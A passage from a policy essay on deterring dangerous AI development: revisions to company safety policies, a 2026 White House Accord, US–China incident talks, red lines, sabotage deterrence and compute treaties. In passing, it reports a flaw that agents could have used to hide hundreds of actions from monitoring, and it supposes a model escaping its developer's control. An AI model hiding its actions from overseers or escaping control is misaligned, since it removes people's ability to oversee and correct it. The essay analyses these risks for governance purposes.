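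OpenAI has since relied more on reviews at fixed stages. A model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company has also built a control system that can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. The ability to stop quickly makes a short pause less disruptive and more likely to work, but it does not affect whether OpenAI will want to stop when a rival is close behind.

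### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each one required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company promised to pause both development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. Transformer, which covers AI policy, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects the change of approach. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix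 of commitments that relate to competitors.

An Anthropic executive told TIME magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The argument has some merit. If one company stops and its rivals do not, one of them will still build the dangerous model, perhaps a few months later and with fewer precautions. The company that stopped also loses revenue, staff and influence over others. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

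OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

However, each company can make this argument about the others. If Anthropic keeps going because OpenAI might, and OpenAI because Google might, they could all cross a line that each would have preferred to respect. A conditional promise could help prevent this if the condition were easy to check, as with a promise to stop for as long as two named rivals also stopped. Anthropic's rivals cannot easily observe whether it has a "significant" lead, so they cannot plan around that condition.

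One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also objected to the change itself, arguing that if the policy had always depended on what other companies did, it could have said so. The commenter described "the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy" as "massive". On this argument, a threshold is not really a limit if the company can move it when it gets close.

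The old promise had an exception. In a footnote to version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so endangered the world. That exception applied only when a rival was already close to causing serious danger, which is a much narrower condition than the lack of a large lead. A reader who missed the footnote would reasonably have taken the policy as a firm commitment.

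An earlier change also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. On 14 May 2025 it published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the range of insiders its next level of security had to stop from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level, and so had to meet only the narrower requirement. That requirement may have been more realistic, because protecting a model against skilled insiders is very difficult, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly criticised the weakening and its timing.

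A company's power to rewrite its promises can make them much weaker deterrents. Suppose that openly breaking a promise would do a company 80 units of harm through lost trust, while rewriting it in advance would do 10. As soon as crossing the line would bring more than 10 units of benefit, the company does better to rewrite the promise, and the harm from breaking it no longer deters anything. Critics can increase the harm from rewriting by objecting publicly, which is partly what the LessWrong commenter and Greenblatt were doing.

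AI companies now revise their safety policies frequently. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four more in the 19 weeks after it. Not all of these revisions loosened the policy. Anthropic reports that version 3.2, in April 2026, let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust a little power over the process, but not the power to order a pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the thresholds.

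The innocent explanation for all this is that companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had seen the models concerned, so some of the original rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary and says that more than two years of experience taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Revising a policy openly, with published reasons, is also more honest than quietly breaking it. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about treaties implies that a promise without enforcement will not last once keeping it becomes burdensome, and Anthropic's pledge fits that prediction. The company is not known to have ever paused a model because of the pledge.

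Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and a policy of continuing development without a clear lead is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. Since the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, Anthropic could argue that it has not broken the commitments, and there is no court or committee to decide whether it has.

### The White House Accord

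The next set of promises came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, but the accord did not restore the pledge to stop. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for these controls.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
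|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and see that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
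| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The promises come from the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and the dates come from the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). CNA lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the new dates have none either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and, to a large extent, what the examination covers. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow those differences.

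The Accord sets no capability threshold, and none of its four layers commits a company to stop or delay a model. A developer could meet every deadline while training the most powerful system it can afford. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord aims to make development safer, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at deterrence. Its controls might prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

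Self-imposed thresholds could influence development indirectly if companies feared that a poor record would lead to a law. The signed text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and it commits the companies to the controls whether or not a law requires them. The prospect of a law would encourage companies to behave well only if doing so made a harsh law less likely.

The dates at least make some failures easy to see. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, which is much easier to answer than whether it has kept its risks acceptably low. Companies are therefore more likely to be caught breaking the simplest promises, but the dates help little with the harder ones, because a newly hired auditor might have narrow access or a short contract.

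OpenAI had already gone somewhat further. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. An earlier trial suggests that such access is useful. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The December agreement sets dates by which each company must hire an auditor, but no deadline for the auditor's first report.

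## Warnings and red lines between governments

The United States and China have promised each other far less about AI than their leading companies have promised the public. They have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. Some campaigners want governments to declare such limits, and some strategists argue that governments will observe them only under threat of sabotage.

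### The US–China incident channel

An American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to set up an emergency line for AI with China, but the talks went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to US chip export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency line revived in 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

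The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, after President Xi's visit to Washington, they announced further talks on AI's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, but the next exchange is promised "by" November in the American one and "in" November in the Chinese one. The agreement was part of a package that also included $30 billion in tariff cuts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks too.

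Neither text explains how the channel will work. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side would be able to warn the other promptly. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

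VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes specialists' views on what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold. California's SB 53 already requires such reports, but developers normally send them to a state office.

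Even a well-run channel would not limit capability, and each government would still choose what to report. Governments will probably use it most readily for incidents that the other side would notice anyway and might mistake for an attack, which is also why they give notice of missile launches. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally disrupted American hospitals, Beijing would have an urgent reason to explain. It would have much less reason to admit that a model had briefly escaped its developer's control inside China, although Washington would probably learn more from that admission about how dangerous Chinese models had become.

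Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government appears to have announced that the AI talks due in November took place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He still saw some value in talks that helped both governments understand the risks.

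### Red lines without a response

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed on something closer to a red line. Bessent said afterwards that both accepted that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government can easily tell whether a person took part in the other's decision, and they could disagree about what counts as "major". The agreement covers how armed forces use AI, so it gives neither country a reason to build less capable models. Bessent said it would not affect their competition for AI supremacy.

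The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asks governments for much more: a political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers report agreement in their workshops on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control over AI, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. They want independent evaluators to test models before deployment and an international body to certify compliance. As with the companies' own thresholds, such tests could stop a release but would affect training only if the developer expected the model to fail.

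Existing law gives negotiators little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Brazil, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. It found 127 prohibitions that applied to general-purpose AI, of which 13 concerned outcomes and the rest concerned uses or capabilities.

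| | Prohibitions on a use | Prohibitions on a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 90 | 24 |
| Legally binding | About half | A fifth |
| Name a way to detect breaches | About half | Two fifths |

Only about five binding prohibitions across the twenty jurisdictions concern what a model can do. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking ability. More than half do not specify who would detect a breach, and by the percentages Schwab and colleagues report, only about eight name a monitor other than the organisation that has to comply.

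These counts treat an article of EU law and a sentence in an ethics guide as equal, so they are a poor measure of the force of the most important rules. One of the paper's authors also works for The Future Society, which helps lead the Global Call. Still, the lack of common wording is an obstacle, because a government could satisfy one document's provisions and violate another's. To prevent loss of control, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, an Australian state's framework calls for limits on self-replication, and a European code calls for developers not to proceed.

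AI researchers disagree about whether red lines would help. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because AI that improves AI could speed up every other danger, but they disagreed about whether to draw a red line there.

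One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A rule against AI improving itself addresses the danger directly, but nobody can say exactly when a developer breaks it, because programmers already use AI tools to write the code that trains the next model. A score on a particular test is much easier to check, but a harmless model might reach it and a dangerous one might not. Netanyahu's 2012 red line on Iranian uranium largely avoided this problem because physics determines roughly how much material a bomb needs. Nobody knows of an equivalent quantity for automated research.

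The researchers also disagreed about when to set a limit, since one set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Supporters could reply that a crude rule is at least hard to manipulate, and one participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Five of the 25 participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and one of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that governments could decide as events unfolded. But 17 expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced research systems increasingly for their own use, where outsiders would have the most trouble seeing them. These arguments are more useful than the study's proportions, because fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations, and Field and colleagues used an AI model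 to help classify their positions. Participants who favoured monitoring valued it mainly for what governments would learn, so their support doesn't show whether it would make a company hold back.

### The threat of sabotage

When governments set a red line without agreeing on a response, $r$, the chance that others respond to a crossing, is uncertain. One much-discussed proposal is meant to make a response nearly certain. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will disable any AI project that threatens to give one country overwhelming power. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction.

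They have little faith in voluntary pauses. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They think states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests suggests this is too sweeping, since the superpowers observed it without such a threat. But they gave up much less by observing that limit than they would by forgoing a chance at decisive military power.

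Their own argument has four premises:

- **Rivals can see the project.** Frontier training needs huge data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could not keep out a superpower's spies without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers.
- **Rivals can disable it.** Large data centres are hard to defend. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and they would still be vulnerable.
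- **Rivals will do so.** If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. A rival has a reason to act in either case.
- **Each side knows all this.** A state that expects to lose its project before completion has no reason to start. No treaty is necessary, only a shared understanding of the situation.

If all four premises hold, this deterrent has an advantage over fines or sanctions, which leave an offender with whatever it gained. Successful sabotage takes away the prize. But the premises have to hold with great confidence, because the chances multiply. Suppose that a project costs $K$, that dominance is worth $V$, and that rivals detect the project with probability $p$, act with probability $r$ and succeed with probability $s$. A state that cares only about these amounts will start if

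$$(1 - p\,r\,s)\,V > K.$$

If each probability is 90%, rivals will stop the project about 73% of the time. With a prize of 1,000, the state can still expect 271 from trying, which is more than the cost of 100, so it goes ahead. Each probability would have to be about 97% to deter it. If the prize were worth only 300, 90% would be enough. The threat is therefore least effective in the situation it is meant for, when a state believes that winning would be worth almost anything.

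If a second rival had the same 73% chance of stopping the project, independently of the first, the combined chance would be about 93% and the state would hold back. However, a project hidden well enough to escape one intelligence service would probably escape others too. The example leaves out the damage from a wider conflict, which would deter the state further but might also deter its rivals from acting.

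Without deterrence, rivals would still stop the project in most cases, but only by attacking it. Stopping it this way could be valuable, but it is much more dangerous than slowing AI with a threat that nobody has to carry out.

### Objections to relying on sabotage

The theory does not settle which projects would justify an attack. A company training its next commercial model and a government seeking dominance might use the same chips in the same buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues say states should make clear in advance how they would respond to each step. They would also use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which could distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary services. But they list defining the thresholds for a response among the hard problems that technology alone cannot solve. Until states agree on those thresholds, a developer could advance in small steps, as Iran did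 with uranium.

Visibility is another weak point. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the standoff is stable only while rivals can see each other's projects well and readily sabotage them. They think both conditions hold today, when frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but could change unpredictably. Security would also have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this, and advise companies to protect their models against terrorist groups and disloyal staff without trying to stop the most capable states. Few governments would want to leave their most valuable technology open to an enemy, particularly since a spy who can watch a project may also be able to steal the model.

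A state could also hide a project or spread it over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. At least hundreds of thousands had no known owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so intelligence agencies presumably know more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, which is reasonable for the largest ones but much less so for small sites linked together. They suggest that once training no longer needs such concentrated computing, AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each one was complying, though they call this idea speculative.

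Sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, and consider it especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage, the same rating they give to an American race for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce the danger by agreeing on the stages of escalation, preferring the least violent response and building data centres far from cities. These measures would limit casualties, but the sabotaged state might still retaliate. Iran raised its uranium enrichment to 60% after sabotage at Natanz in 2021. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, but they leave room for carefully designed deterrence as another alternative to racing.

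Finally, the deterrent lasts only as long as sabotage works. A completed model that its owner has copied to many places is much harder to disable than a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They expect fear of attack to encourage states to accept verification so that they can develop AI safely from attack. But that fear could also make states refuse verification. Coe and Vaynman found that states resist inspection when they fear the inspector will use the information against them, and under this strategy the inspector has openly threatened to do so.

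Hendrycks and colleagues say their theory already describes relations between the AI superpowers, but the evidence so far cannot confirm this. American and Chinese developers have continued to train more capable models, and neither government has publicly claimed to have disabled the other's work. Perhaps neither government considers current projects dangerous enough to attack, or perhaps neither would carry out a threat to do so.

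### Treaties with a monitored band and a ban

A treaty could replace states' guesses about what their rivals will tolerate with agreed thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, described earlier, sets two, with monitoring from $10^{22}$ operations and a ban above $10^{24}$. In 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of $10^{27}$ operations, which would allow larger models than any released by early that year. The thousandfold gap between the ban and Aguirre's cap mostly reflects different views of how close today's models are to serious danger.

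The draft treaty's lower figures make it much harder to police. An H100 chip running at half speed performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so a thousand of them could reach the ban in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}.$$

Such a site would use roughly one megawatt, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. A single server with eight of these chips could reach the monitored threshold of $10^{22}$ in about 29 days.

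Scher and colleagues therefore want states to move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only this one had that requirement. Four of the eight, including Aguirre's, would require approval before training. Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites, but Aguirre's and one other listed no method of finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that gap to matter more as dangerous models come to need less compute. Inspectors could still watch known chips and track new ones from the factory, but they would struggle to find the rest.

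*The Closing Window*, which builds on the draft treaty and comes from the same institute, explains why monitoring alone would not be enough. A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights may take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. If monitors discovered a dangerous model after training and its owner promised to delete it, nobody could verify that every copy was gone, whereas inspectors with access to uranium can at least weigh it. A limit on AI therefore has to stop the training run itself.

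More efficient training is another reason to combine a ban with a monitored band below it. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs $10^{24}$ operations today would need only $10^{22}$ after about 13 months at the fastest rate, or a little over four years at the slowest. The monitored band gives governments that much time to notice and lower the ban's threshold, if they can agree to. The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but compliance with that restriction would be much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

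Even under a ban, states must expect consequences for cheating, including military force in extreme cases. *The Closing Window* accepts this, and that leaders may be unwilling to use force. It suggests that governments worried enough to halt their own AI projects would probably also enforce the ban on others. There is reason to doubt this, since governments that greatly feared an Iranian bomb were still slow to act on Iran's enrichment. But the treaty would give states a reason to hold back that an undefined threat of sabotage does not, because a state that kept to a verified ban could expect its rivals to leave it alone.

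### Monitoring now for a limit later

Governments that see no need for a ban today may still want to be able to impose one later. Barnett and Scher use the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together. *The Closing Window* argues that governments could lose this option without deciding to give it up. It describes political obstacles, such as a refusal to allow inspections, as reversible. But governments would find it almost impossible to undo the release of dangerous models or the discovery of much more efficient ways to train them. The argument for preparing early is that nobody can predict when these changes will happen.

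The preparations would be fairly modest. Governments would keep records of where AI chips are, pay for research into monitoring hardware, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and try to keep chip production concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. This makes new chips unusually easy to track for now, but nobody can be sure of finding a chip that left the factory years ago without a record.

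These measures could be worth taking even if they deterred no one at first, because they would shorten the time between a decision to impose a limit and the day governments could enforce it. Developers might then take the prospect of a limit more seriously, but they might also speed up their work. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand.

Governments might also build the ability to monitor and never use it to restrain anyone. Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate AI in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. Good information can even make delay easier to defend, as it probably did with Iran. A law that specified in advance which findings would trigger a limit could reduce the temptation to delay.

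*The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help each judge whether the other was approaching dangerous capabilities. A government planning sabotage could also use the list of locations, so the two countries would probably have to give up the threat of sabotage, or at least restrict it to breaches of an agreed limit, before either would trust the exchange. Nothing either government has made public about their new dialogue goes that far.
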